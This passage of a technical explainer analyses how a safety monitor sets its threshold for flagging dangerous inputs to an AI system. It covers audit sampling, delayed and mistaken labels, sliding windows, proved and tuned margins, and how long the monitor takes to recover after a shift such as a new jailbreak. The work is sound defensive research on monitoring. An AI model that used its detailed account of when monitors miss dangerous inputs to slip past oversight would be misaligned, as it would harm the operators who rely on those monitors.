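Auditing fewer inputs saves work but makes the estimate noisier, because it then depends on a few misses with large weights. If the operator divides by the number of relevant inputs, each one contributes 1/p with probability mp and otherwise zero. The variance per relevant example is therefore

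m/p − m²

With a miss rate of 4%, the variance per relevant example is 0.038 when reviewers see everything and 0.198 when they audit one passed input in five. (Dividing by the sum of the weights lowers the second figure only to 0.186.) With the audit, a window therefore needs about five times as many relevant examples to give the same precision.

The table applies this to the running example. It shows what the operator needs for a standard error of 0.5 percentage points when the threshold is set so that the monitor misses 4%.

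| Audit rate | Labels per 1,000 inputs | Variance per relevant example | Relevant examples needed | Inputs needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.038 | 1,540 | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| 40% | 578 | 0.098 | 3,940 | 19,700 | 11,400 |
| 20% | 437 | 0.198 | 7,940 | 39,700 | 17,300 |
| 10% | 367 | 0.398 | 15,900 | 79,700 | 29,200 |
| 5% | 332 | 0.798 | 31,900 | 159,700 | 53,000 |

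A low audit rate reduces the daily workload but increases the total number of labels needed to reach a given precision, because the estimate takes longer and reviewers must also label the inputs flagged in the meantime. An operator who suspects a shift and wants a new estimate quickly should therefore audit everything for a short time, then return to a lower rate once the threshold has settled.

Yamada and colleagues found that the audit rate had little effect on the miss rate or the pass rate. They varied it from 5% to 40% on simulated scores with the same distributions as in the running example. The final miss rate stayed between 4.0% and 4.3%, and the pass rate changed by less than one point, while the number of labels rose from about 36,000 to 60,000 per 100,000 inputs. But the inputs in this test never shifted, and the estimate could use all of the roughly 20,000 relevant inputs in the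 stream. With that many inputs, even the noisy estimate at a 5% audit rate has a standard error of only about 0.6 points. The estimate would be noisier for a monitor that has to recover from a shift with a few thousand examples.

The audit rate can vary between inputs. As long as each passed input has a known, nonzero chance of being audited, the operator can weight each miss by one over that chance. In the running example, 88% of the misses score between 0.58 and 4, but only 27% of the passed normal inputs do. If reviewers audit 40% of the passed inputs in this range and 12% of those above it, they do the same number of audits as at a flat 20%, and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The risk is that a shift moves dangerous inputs to very high scores. If their mean jumped to 10, most of the misses would score above 4, where reviewers audit only 12% of passed inputs.

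### How long the examples take to arrive

The precision of the threshold depends on the number of relevant examples, so a monitor's recovery time in hours depends on how often those examples arrive. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured the start-up time of their monitor, which flags every input until it has enough examples to compute a safe threshold. This took 1,770 inputs when one in five was relevant and 14,167 when one in forty was, which is about 354 relevant examples in both cases.

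The next table extends this to a stream in which one input in a thousand is relevant. The recovery times are for the earlier monitor with a 5,000-example window, which needed 1,740 relevant inputs to return to its target when reviewers labelled everything. The times in days assume 10,000 inputs a day. The last column uses the threshold from before the jump, 0.58.

| Relevant inputs | Inputs until start-up ends | Inputs until recovery | Recovery time | Audits per miss found |
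|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 1,770 | 8,700 | 21 hours | 72 |
| One in forty | 14,167 | 69,600 | 7 days | 700 |
| One in a thousand | 354,000 | 1.74 million | 174 days | 17,800 |

When dangerous inputs are rare, almost every audit finds a normal input and recovery takes months. Raising the audit rate reveals more of the misses but doesn't increase the number of dangerous inputs. The monitor misses about the same number of dangerous inputs before it recovers in all three streams, because the total depends on how many arrive as well as on how long recovery takes. An operator who expects one attack a day should therefore judge a method by the misses it allows after a shift as well as by the days it takes to recover.

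### Late and mistaken labels

The algorithms of Vishwakarma and Yamada and their colleagues obtain each label immediately and update the threshold before the next input arrives. In practice, labels can take much longer. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues) gives the examples of medical diagnosis and credit scoring, where the predicted outcome is not yet known.

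If every label arrives 5,000 rounds late, the monitor with the 5,000-example window receives no labels from after the jump for the first 5,000 rounds, and its miss rate stays at 6.1% during that time. It recovers 13,700 rounds after the jump instead of 8,700.

Delays do more harm when they differ between flagged and passed inputs. Suppose reviewers review flagged inputs within hours but take a week to finish auditing passed ones. At 10,000 inputs a day, a window of the latest 5,000 relevant inputs covers two and a half days, so it contains no audited misses. The estimated miss rate drops to zero and the threshold falls. To prevent this, the operator should add a day's inputs to the window only after reviewers have finished that day's audits, even though this delays all of that day's labels until the last one is ready.

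Reviewers also make mistakes, but Yamada and colleagues assume that they don't and leave noisy labels for future work. The assumption matters most in the audits, where normal inputs greatly outnumber misses. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of normal inputs dangerous, 1,000 inputs from before the jump yield 10 real misses and about 7 false ones. The estimated miss rate is then 8.2%, the same as the true rate after the jump, so the operator would raise the threshold to about 2.2 and needlessly review another 77 normal inputs per 1,000.

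If one input in a thousand is relevant, the same 1% error produces ten false "dangerous" labels for every real one. The estimated miss rate at the correct threshold is then 81%. To bring that estimate down to 5%, the monitor would have to flag about 95% of normal inputs. A second reviewer can prevent most of this with little extra work, by checking only the audited inputs that the first reviewer called dangerous. In the running example, that is three or four per 1,000 inputs.

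Overlooked misses are more dangerous because they can make the estimated miss rate too low. The estimate stays correct if reviewers overlook the same share of dangerous inputs in the queue and in the audits. But they may overlook a larger share in the audits, because the inputs that passed look the most normal and a reviewer who knows they passed may check them less carefully. Suppose that after the jump reviewers recognise all the flagged dangerous inputs but only half of the audited ones. The estimate is then 4.3% while the true rate is 8.2%, so the monitor wrongly appears to meet its target. Mixing audited and flagged inputs in one queue, without showing which is which, removes one cause of this error.

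### Correcting predictions with a few labels

A second model can label inputs far more cheaply than a person can, and a small number of human labels can correct its errors. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use this idea to track how often a deployed model is wrong. At each step they estimate the error rate as

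η × (predicted error rate on unlabelled inputs) + (true error rate on labelled inputs) − η × (predicted error rate on labelled inputs)

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions. If the predictions are 3 points too high on average, they are too high by the same amount in both places and the bias cancels. The estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are, provided that η depends only on past data.

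Good predictions reduce the variance. With n labelled and N unlabelled inputs per step, the best η multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ²N/(N + n), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true errors. Zhang and colleagues used one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. With these numbers, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance as much as collecting about 30% more labels would, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it as much as collecting about four times as many.

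The gains in their experiments were modest. They compared three monitors that sound an alarm when the average error since the start has clearly exceeded a limit. In a test on increasingly noisy photographs, the true average passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only the labelled inputs at about step 800, while a label-free monitor raised none during the test. In another test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. The alarm came sooner with a stronger predictor, after an average of 450 steps with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 with a small open model.

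A weak predictor can even delay the alarm. The formula can give values from −η to 1 + η, while a true error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the confidence bound has to allow for the wider range. Zhang and colleagues show in an approximate analysis that predictions speed up the alarm only if they reduce the variance enough to offset the wider range.

To use the method for a threshold monitor, the operator needs labelled inputs that are a random sample of current traffic. The review queue is not a random sample, so the operator has to apply the audit weights or keep only some of the flagged inputs. The method estimates an average over all inputs, such as the share that are dangerous and pass, so its result depends on how common dangerous inputs are. To get the miss rate, the operator also has to estimate the share of inputs that are dangerous and divide by it.

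The predictor also has to recognise dangerous inputs that the monitor passes. If it repeats the monitor's decisions, it predicts no misses and adds no information. A shift in the inputs can have the same effect, for instance when a new jailbreak gets past both models. The human labels still keep the estimate unbiased, but the operator loses the predictor's extra precision just when the threshold needs correcting.

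### Detecting harm without new labels

Amoukou and colleagues use no labels after deployment. They train a second model on older labelled data to predict the size of the main model's error on each input. They then choose a cut-off that separates inputs with large errors from the rest, allowing at most 20% of the selected inputs to be false discoveries (inputs on which the main model does well). In deployment they track the share of inputs above the cut-off, subtract the share of false discoveries found in the old data, and raise an alarm if the result has clearly grown.

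The limit on false alarms holds if the share of inputs that are false discoveries is no larger in deployment than it was in the old data. Amoukou and colleagues found that this was true only about half the time on their own test shifts, though the excess was often less than one percentage point. On thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 2% false alarms. In both tests it did much better than averaging the predicted errors directly.

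For a safety monitor, the larger problem is that the alarm may not go off when it is needed. The second model learned to recognize errors from old data. If both it and the monitor score new dangerous inputs as harmless, the share above the cut-off doesn't change. Even a correct alarm doesn't give the operator relevant examples for computing a new threshold. The alarm is best used to signal when to raise the audit rate, in addition to regular audits, which can reveal shifts the second model misses.

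*Online Adaptive Anomaly Thresholding with Confidence Sequences* (Sun, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2024) sets the threshold without labels. It defines an anomaly as any input whose score is among a fixed share of the most unusual, such as the top 1%, and assumes that the operator knows this share. The threshold is then a quantile of all the scores, which the monitor can estimate without knowing which inputs are dangerous. The monitor computes a time-uniform confidence interval for this quantile and abstains on inputs that score inside it. When intervals computed from earlier and later scores no longer overlap, the monitor discards the earlier scores.

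The method worked well in simulations that matched the definition. On streams of 2,000 scores with shifts, it made about 5 mistakes on average, while three common alternatives made between 195 and 225. But it abstained on 33% of the inputs, which is a heavy load if each one goes to a reviewer. The theory assumes that scores are independent and that changes are abrupt and far enough apart to detect. Sun and colleagues state that their algorithms don't apply to gradual drift.

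The definition itself fails when the share of dangerous inputs changes, or when dangerous inputs start to look more normal. In the running example, the correct threshold before the jump flags 27.7% of all inputs. If the operator keeps flagging that share after the jump, the threshold rises only from 0.58 to 0.72, and the monitor misses 7.6% of dangerous inputs. If the scores keep their original distributions but the share of dangerous inputs doubles to two in five, the threshold falls to −4.1 and the monitor misses 32% of dangerous inputs. A threshold computed from audited labels would have stayed at 0.58 and missed 5%.

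## Computing the threshold from all data so far

The simplest way to compute the threshold is to use all the labels reviewers have supplied, giving every relevant example since deployment the same weight. Vishwakarma and colleagues built their 2024 algorithm on this cumulative estimate and proved that it keeps the miss rate within the target while the inputs stay the same. If the inputs change after a long stable period, the estimate can take a very long time to adjust.

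### The procedure

1. The threshold starts at its highest value, so the monitor flags every input and reviewers label them all.
2. After each round, the algorithm estimates the miss rate at candidate thresholds on a fixed grid. It uses every relevant example so far and counts each audited miss 1/p times, where p is the audit rate.
3. It adds a safety margin, ψ, which shrinks as examples accumulate.
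4. It chooses the lowest candidate at which the estimate plus the margin is at most α. If no candidate qualifies, the monitor keeps flagging everything.

The estimated miss rate never rises when the threshold rises, so the algorithm can use a binary search. With 1,000 candidates it needs about ten tests per round.

In the running example, the margin used in the experiments is 3.0 percentage points after 1,000 relevant examples. The estimate may then be at most 2.0%, so no more than 20 of the 1,000 examples may score above the threshold. This puts the threshold at about 2.2, where the monitor passes 80% of normal inputs. After 10,000 relevant examples the margin is 1.0 point, the threshold is 0.99 and the pass rate is 87%. The correct threshold, 0.58, would pass 89%. (These figures and the other calculations for the running example use expected values and, unless stated otherwise, leave out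 the extra variance from auditing.)

### Why the margin covers all times and all thresholds

Without a margin, the threshold is too low about half the time. When Vishwakarma and colleagues omitted the margin, the miss rate exceeded the target.

A textbook margin for a single sample size isn't enough either, because the algorithm uses it every round and each use adds another chance of failure. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) gives the limit for independent data. A margin that stays below √(2α(1 − α) log log n / n) by some constant factor is certain to fail at some point. The double logarithm grows slowly, from 2.2 at ten thousand examples to 2.6 at a million, so the extra width needed for protection at all times is manageable. For bounds on a whole distribution, Howard and Ramdas find that this protection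 roughly doubles the width.

The margin also has to allow for the search over thresholds. Among 1,000 candidates, some will have estimates that are too low by chance, and an algorithm looking for the lowest acceptable threshold tends to pick one of them. A margin that holds for all candidates at once is valid for whichever one the algorithm picks.

A monitor with unchanging inputs needs less protection than this. If the algorithm picks a threshold that is too low, the estimate at every higher candidate is no larger than the one it accepted. The estimate just below the correct threshold must then also be too low, so a margin valid at that one point would have prevented the mistake. But when the inputs change, the correct threshold moves, and a margin for one fixed point no longer protects the monitor.

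### The proved margin

Vishwakarma and colleagues derive this margin:

ψ = √( (3c/N) × [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2|Λ|/δ)] )

N is the number of labelled relevant examples, |Λ| is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The factor c = 1 − β + β/p² accounts for audits, where β is the share of the N examples that came from audits. If reviewers have labelled everything, c is 1. In the running example, c is about 1.2 with an audit rate of 20%.

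The bounds of Howard and Ramdas require independent examples, but in this algorithm past data determine the current threshold, which determines which inputs reviewers label. The weighted deviations from the true miss rate still average zero given the past, so their running total is a martingale, with no systematic drift. *Sharp Finite-Time Iterated-Logarithm Martingale Concentration* (Balsubramani, 2014) bounds how far such a total can get from zero, at all times after a starting point, if each step has a known maximum size. Vishwakarma and colleagues use a maximum of 1 for a flagged example and 1/p for an audited one. They divide δ equally among the candidate thresholds, so |Λ| appears in the formula.

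The proof is weak here because Balsubramani's theorem requires the maximum step sizes to be constants, but nobody knows in advance whether an example will come from an audit. A limit set in advance would have to be 1/p for every example that might pass. With p = 0.2, that would raise c to as much as 25 and make the margin about five times as wide. Someone may be able to prove a similar bound from the observed step sizes, but this theorem doesn't provide one. Yamada and colleagues define c and N differently in their later version, but the product cN is still the sum of the squared weights, and they apply the theorem in the same way.

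Even with c = 1, the proved margin is too wide for the running example. With 1,000 candidate thresholds and the experiments' δ of 20%, the margin is 6.4 points after 10,000 relevant examples. It falls to 5 points only after about 16,600, so the monitor would flag everything for the first 83,000 of the simulation's 100,000 rounds.

### The tuned margin and what it gives up

For their experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues kept the form of the bound but replaced its constants:

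ψ = 0.5 × √( (c/N) × [log log(0.75cN) + log(1/δ)] )

They chose the constants by simulating a fair coin. For each combination of constants, they tossed the coin 10,000 times, estimated its bias after every toss and checked whether the true value was within the margin. They repeated this 100 times and picked constants that kept the average failure rate below 5%.

This test is much weaker than the proof it replaces. It measures how often the margin fails at a given toss, but a monitor's guarantee has to cover failure at *any* time. A single coin also represents only one candidate threshold, and the tuned formula has no term for the number of candidates. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the monitor that the researchers tested. In their experiments with unchanging inputs, the miss rate stayed below 5% with the tuned margin, but also with a Hoeffding margin, a textbook bound that is valid only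 at a single time.

The margin was tuned for a fair coin, which varies more than an event with a 5% chance, so it is wide when reviewers label everything. At 10,000 relevant examples, it is about five standard errors. With an audit rate of 20%, the standard error more than doubles but c widens the margin by only a tenth, so the margin falls to about 2.4 standard errors. With an audit rate of 5%, it falls to 1.5. An operator who audits few inputs should therefore repeat the simulation with audit weights before relying on these constants.

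The table compares the tuned margin with proved ones. All figures assume complete labelling and δ = 20%.

| Margin | What it covers | Size at 10,000 relevant examples | Relevant examples before the first usable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vishwakarma and colleagues, proved | All times, 1,000 thresholds | 6.4 points | 16,600 |
| Howard and Ramdas, all quantiles | All times, all thresholds | 2.6 points | 2,710 |
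| Howard and Ramdas, one quantile | All times, the correct threshold | 0.9 points | 470 |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues, tuned | No proof | 1.0 point | 330 |

An operator who can label every input therefore has little reason to use the tuned margin. The one-quantile bound of Howard and Ramdas is about as narrow and has a proof, though its start-up is about 40% longer. The bound does not apply if the operator labels only a sample of the inputs that pass.

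The published value of the second constant, 0.75, may be a misprint, because Vishwakarma and colleagues report searching for it between 1.5 and 4.75. The formula gives the first usable threshold after about 332 relevant examples with 0.75, but after 354 with 2.75, which matches the number they measured. The choice changes the longer recovery times below by only a few percent.

### What the theorem promises

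The theorem applies to the proved margin. It assumes that the inputs are independent, that their distributions never change, and that the scores have thin tails. Three statements then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

The first guarantee, about safety, is that the true miss rate stays at most α once cN has reached 173 log(8/δ). With δ = 20% and complete labelling, that takes about 640 relevant examples. The tuned monitor starts letting inputs through after 354, before this guarantee would begin.

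The second limits the time until the monitor finds a usable threshold and can stop flagging everything. If γ is the share of inputs that are relevant, this takes at most

(2K₁/(γα²)) × log( (4K₂/δ) × log(K₃/α) ) + (1/γ²) × log(4/δ)

rounds, where K₁, K₂ and K₃ are constants. (If the safety guarantee starts later than this, the operator has to wait for that instead.) The main term is inversely proportional to γ and to the square of the target.

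The third statement gives an upper limit on the time until the miss rate is less than η below the target, at which point the monitor is no longer much stricter than necessary. The formula is the same, with η/2 in place of α, but the limit also requires the estimated miss rate at the chosen threshold to be within η/2 of the target.

Vishwakarma and colleagues measured these times with the tuned margin and averaged them over ten runs. The right-hand columns show how many rounds the monitor took to get within a given distance of the 5% target.

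| Share of relevant inputs | First usable threshold | Within 2.5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1.5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 6,500 | 9,004 | 28,943 | 40,240 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 17,312 | 26,435 | 35,517 | 50,748 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 32,473 | 39,864 | 47,143 | 53,971 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 37,534 | 70,559 | 71,089 | 93,011 |

The start-up times follow the theory closely, but the times to near-optimality are far less regular. With 20% relevant inputs, the time to get within one point of the target has a standard deviation of 37,751 rounds, nearly as large as the average. With 2.5% relevant inputs, 100,000 rounds contain only about 2,500 of them, and the margin is then still 1.9 points. The monitor can get within one point of the target by then only if its estimate happens to be too low, so getting there reliably probably takes longer than 93,011 rounds.

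A stricter target delays the first usable threshold. Yamada and colleagues varied the target on the same simulated scores, with a margin 30% wider because their system also retrains its scoring function. The first usable threshold came after 209 rounds for a target of 20%, 672 for 10%, 2,534 for 5% and 66,004 for 1%. With the 1% target, the monitor passed 50% of normal inputs after 100,000 rounds, while the best possible threshold would have passed 71%.

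### What a shift does to the estimate

Suppose the monitor has collected n₀ relevant examples before a jump and m since. The old examples then have the weight n₀/(n₀ + m) in the estimate. Let M_old(λ) and M_new(λ) be the miss rates at threshold λ for inputs from before and after the jump. The expected estimate is

(n₀ × M_old(λ) + m × M_new(λ)) / (n₀ + m)

A monitor without a safety margin sets this equal to α. Rearranging gives the amount by which its true miss rate exceeds the target:

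M_new(λ) − α = (n₀/m) × (α − M_old(λ))

If the jump requires a stricter threshold, the monitor raises its threshold, and M_old falls below α. The right-hand side is then positive for every m, so the miss rate approaches the target but never reaches it. In the running example, where n₀ is 10,000, the miss rate is still 6.3% after 10,000 new relevant examples and 5.2% after 90,000.

The safety margin makes recovery possible. At the new correct threshold of 1.58, the monitor would miss only 2.9% of the old relevant inputs, which is b = 2.1 points below the target. The old examples therefore make the estimate at that threshold too low by b × n₀/(n₀ + m). The monitor is back within its target once this bias shrinks to the size of the margin.

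The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/(n₀ + m), while the margin shrinks only like 1/√(n₀ + m), so the bias eventually falls below it. With the tuned margin and c = 1, the two are equal when

n₀ + m = 4b²n₀² / [log log(0.75(n₀ + m)) + log(1/δ)]

The expression in square brackets is about 4 and hardly changes, so the total number of examples needed grows roughly with the square of n₀.

For the running example, with 10,000 old relevant examples, this gives about 34,400 new ones, or 172,000 rounds. The next table shows how the monitor recovers.

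| New relevant examples | Rounds since the jump | Weight of old examples | Safety margin | Threshold | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.97 points | 0.99 | 6.7% |
| 2,500 | 12,500 | 80% | 0.87 points | 1.18 | 6.1% |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 67% | 0.80 points | 1.29 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 50% | 0.70 points | 1.42 | 5.4% |
| 20,000 | 100,000 | 33% | 0.57 points | 1.52 | 5.1% |
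| 34,400 | 172,000 | 23% | 0.47 points | 1.58 | 5.0% |

The simulation ends 50,000 rounds after the jump, when the expected miss rate is still 5.4%. Over the whole recovery, the monitor misses about 120 more dangerous inputs than it would at a 5% miss rate, and almost half of these extra misses come in the first 25,000 rounds. The monitor with the 5,000-example window described earlier misses only about 9 more than it would at 5%.

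The exact point of recovery is hard to predict because the miss rate falls slowly towards the end. An error of 0.1 points in the estimate, about one standard error at that stage, can move the recovery point by thousands of examples in either direction. Audits at a rate of 20% would widen the margin by about a tenth and shorten the expected recovery by about a quarter, but they would make the estimate noisier.

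A longer stable history makes recovery much slower:

| Relevant examples before the jump | Rounds before the jump | New relevant examples needed | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 25,000 | 6,500 | 32,500 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 34,400 | 172,000 |
| 20,000 | 100,000 | 152,000 | 760,000 |
| 40,000 | 200,000 | 631,000 | 3.2 million |

With 2,000 old examples, the margin is 2.1 points, just enough to cover the jump, so the miss rate never rises above 5%. Beyond about 2,050 examples, the margin no longer covers the jump. As the history grows further, the monitor passes more normal inputs but becomes more vulnerable to a jump.

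Larger jumps take longer to correct, up to a limit, because the gap b can't exceed the target. It comes close to 5 points when almost no old inputs score above the new threshold, as in the earlier extreme case where the mean jumps from −6 to 10. In that case, with 10,000 old relevant examples, the monitor passes more than 90% of the first 400 dangerous inputs, because they make up less than 4% of all the examples and hardly affect the estimate. Full recovery takes about 1.2 million rounds.

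### Why a better margin doesn't solve the problem

The theorem doesn't apply after a jump, but some bounds hold however the inputs change. Mineiro and Howard (2023), in *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity*, gave the first of these to cover all times and all thresholds at once. They bound the error on a fixed set of points that gets finer and finer, and they extend the method to weighted examples, the kind that audits produce. The bound is wider when the scores concentrate in a narrow range.

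Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, take the points from the data. Each new score falls in a gap between earlier scores and splits it. The width of the bound at a threshold depends on how many splits have narrowed the gap around that threshold. If the scores arrive in random order, this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. With 10,000 fully labelled examples and a typical 18 splits, the margin is about 3 points.

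An adversary can make both bounds useless at some threshold. In the method of Hultberg and colleagues, the adversary must supply a stream in which every new score falls into the gap around that threshold. Some weakness of this kind is unavoidable without assumptions about the inputs, because the estimate then need not converge at every threshold.

Even when these bounds are narrow, they apply to the average of all the distributions since the start. They guarantee that today's threshold would have kept the average miss rate within the target if the monitor had used it since deployment. In the running example, the threshold is 1.42 after 10,000 new relevant examples have arrived since the jump. It misses 3.2% of the old relevant inputs and 5.4% of the new ones, an average of 4.3%. The guarantee holds even though the monitor misses too many of the inputs it now receives. To recover sooner, the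 operator has to give the old examples less weight.

### When to keep all the data

If the inputs are stable, the cumulative estimate is the best choice because its margin keeps shrinking. After 20,000 relevant examples, the tuned margin is 0.7 points, half that of a monitor that uses only the latest 5,000. The cumulative estimate remains the best choice after a shift that affects only normal inputs or only the ratio of normal to dangerous inputs.

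A shift towards lower scores is also safe. If the mean falls from −6 to −7 after 10,000 relevant examples, the threshold is still 0.42 instead of −0.42 after another 10,000, so reviewers see about 26 more normal inputs per 1,000 than they need to.

Keeping all the data also makes sense when dangerous inputs are rare. The margin absorbs the running example's jump until there are 2,050 examples, which take nearly seven months to collect in the earlier stream with ten relevant inputs a day. Discarding examples before then would cause more needless reviews, with no benefit to the operator for a jump of this size.

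Operators who retrain the scoring function may have to start a new history anyway. Yamada and colleagues' proof covers a version of their system that sets each new scoring function's threshold using only examples collected after that function was trained. The previous function and its threshold stay in use until the new one has a usable threshold. Regular retraining therefore keeps n₀ small in that version, but the system they tested also kept using older examples.

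## Computing the threshold from a sliding window and choosing its length

For streams that shift, Vishwakarma and colleagues propose computing the threshold from a sliding window of the w most recent relevant examples. When reviewers identify a new relevant example, it replaces the oldest one in the window. The rest of the procedure stays the same, except that the safety margin depends on w instead of the total number of examples.

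For a threshold λ, the estimated miss rate is

(total weight of the window's examples that score above λ) / (total weight of all the window's examples)

The weights are the audit weights described earlier.

The window's length is measured in relevant examples, not rounds. When dangerous inputs become rarer, the margin therefore keeps its width, but the window reaches further back in time. In the earlier stream with ten relevant inputs a day, a window of 5,000 examples covers 500 days.

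### How quickly the monitor recovers

Suppose the window is full when the inputs change, and m new relevant examples have arrived since. The window still holds w − m old ones. As in the previous section, b is the gap between the target and the share of old dangerous inputs that would pass at the new correct threshold. It is 2.1 percentage points in the running example. The old examples make the estimate at that threshold too low by b(1 − m/w), and the monitor is back within its target once this bias is no larger than the margin ψ. That happens at

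m = w(1 − ψ/b)

If the margin is at least b, the miss rate never rises above the target. Otherwise, apart from sampling error, recovery takes fewer than w new relevant examples, because after w of them the window contains only new examples. The formula doesn't include the length of the monitor's history before the window, which largely determined the recovery time with the cumulative estimate.

With w = 5,000, the margin is 1.4 points and the monitor recovers after about 1,750 new relevant examples, or 8,700 rounds. With w = 10,000, the margin is 1.0 point and recovery takes about 5,350 examples, or 26,700 rounds. Doubling the window roughly triples the recovery time because more old examples must be replaced and the narrower margin offsets less of the bias. Recovery with the cumulative estimate took 172,000 rounds.

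The difference is greater for a large jump. If the mean score of dangerous inputs jumps from −6 to 10, b is close to 5 points, and the monitor with the 5,000-example window recovers after about 3,640 relevant examples, or 18,200 rounds. With the cumulative estimate, recovery takes 1.2 million rounds. The windowed monitor still lets through nearly all of the first 180 dangerous inputs after the jump, because its rule allows 182 misses among 5,000 examples.

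The table gives the figures for other window lengths, calculated from expected values with the tuned margin and complete labelling. The pass rate is the rate the monitor settles at after the jump. With perfect knowledge of the distributions, it could reach 83.6%. Needless reviews are normal inputs that went to reviewers but would have passed at the correct threshold. Extra misses are misses beyond the 5% that the target allows.

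| Window | Margin | Pass rate | Needless reviews per 1,000 inputs | Miss rate just after the jump | Rounds to recover | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 points | 71.9% | 94 | 3.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2.1 points | 76.6% | 56 | 5.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1.7 points | 78.2% | 43 | 5.5% | 2,500 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 1.4 points | 79.7% | 32 | 6.1% | 8,700 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point | 81.0% | 21 | 6.7% | 26,700 | 42 |
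| 15,000 | 0.8 points | 81.5% | 17 | 6.7% | 46,300 | 74 |

The last two windows have the same miss rate just after the jump because only 10,000 relevant examples exist by then, too few to fill the longest window.

The two shortest windows keep the miss rate within the target throughout, but only because their margins are so wide that the monitor was already stricter than it needed to be. This strictness gives reviewers extra work every day, whether or not a jump comes. An operator could get the same protection against this jump by keeping a longer window and setting a fixed minimum of 1.58 for the threshold. The short window has an advantage if nobody foresaw the shift.

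Discarding old examples can also hurt when old conditions return. Suppose the mean alternates between −6 and −5, staying at each value for longer than it takes to fill the window. With w = 5,000, the monitor lowers its threshold during every easy period, and the miss rate jumps to 6.1% again at the start of every hard period.

### When a window is too short to work

No threshold can qualify unless the margin is smaller than the target. A cumulative estimate eventually meets this condition. If a sliding window is too short, it never meets the condition, and the monitor flags every input for as long as it runs.

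For a 5% target, the window must hold at least as many relevant examples as the cumulative estimate needs to start up, about 330 with the tuned margin and 16,600 with the proved one. At that minimum length, the only threshold allowed is one above every score in the window. Reducing the proved margin to 2.5 points, half the target, takes about 67,700 relevant examples, or 338,000 rounds of the running example.

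The published experiments used windows of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 examples. The proved margins for these lengths are 9.0, 6.4 and 5.3 points respectively, and none of the monitors would ever have passed an input with them. All the evidence on how sliding windows perform in this setting therefore comes from monitors with tuned margins, for which there is no proof.

A stricter target also raises the minimum number of relevant examples. For a target of 1%, even the tuned margin requires about 9,500, so the 5,000-example window is too short.

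### Why the guarantee fails over time

A monitor with a fixed window can't keep its miss rate within the target forever, even if the inputs never change. Unlike a cumulative estimate, which settles because each new example carries less weight than the one before, a window's estimate keeps fluctuating. After w new examples, it depends on an entirely new sample, which brings a new chance of a large error, while the margin stays the same.

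Noonan (2018), in *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of normal random variables*, considers the sum of the latest L independent normal variables and states that, for any L and any limit, the probability that the sum has crossed the limit tends to 1 over time. Fang's earlier finding, that a guarantee over a fixed window is useful only for a limited period, has a similar cause.

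In practice, the operator cares about how long it takes for the first failure to occur. *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables* (Noonan and Zhigljavsky, 2019) gives simple formulas for the average wait, which stay accurate when the variables are not exactly normal. The wait depends on how many standard errors the margin covers. If reviewers label everything, the 5,000-example window has a margin of 4.4 standard errors. A normal approximation then gives a wait of about 10,000 windows, or 250 million rounds, which is long enough that the operator can ignore the risk of failure.

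Auditing makes failures much more common. With an audit rate of 20%, this window's margin is 1.5 points and the standard error is about 0.6 points. The window contains about 35 audited misses on average, and each counts as five. If it happens to contain only about 20, the threshold ends up too low.

In the running example without a jump, the threshold is too low roughly 0.5% of the time. A new episode begins about once every 20 to 40 windows, or every 500,000 to one million rounds, which is every 50 to 100 days at 10,000 inputs a day. The shorter interval assumes the estimate is normally distributed, and the longer one allows for the skewed distribution of the audit counts. An episode typically lasts a few thousand rounds and raises the true miss rate a few tenths of a percentage point above 5%. With an audit rate of 5%, the margin covers only about 1.6 standard errors, and the threshold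 is too low about 6% of the time.

An operator who knows how long the monitor will run can widen the margin accordingly. To keep the chance of any failure below 20% over 100 windows, or 2.5 million rounds, the margin must cover about 3.6 standard errors. With 5,000 examples and a 20% audit rate, the margin is about 2.1 points, and the pass rate after the jump would be about 77% instead of 79%. If the monitor has no end date, the operator would have to lengthen the window over time or accept occasional failures.

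Audited misses also move the threshold even when the inputs haven't changed. Each one raises the estimate by about 0.1 points when it enters the 5,000-example window and lowers it by the same amount when it leaves.

### What the experiments found

Vishwakarma and colleagues tested several window sizes on the running example's simulated stream and on the CIFAR-10 image stream described earlier, repeating each test ten times. Both streams shifted at round 50,000.

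In both settings, monitors with a window recovered sooner than the monitor without one, and those with shorter windows recovered soonest. However, monitors with shorter windows also settled further from the best achievable pass rate. On a stream with no shift, the 5,000-example window behaved much like the cumulative estimate but varied more from run to run, as expected from the calculations above.

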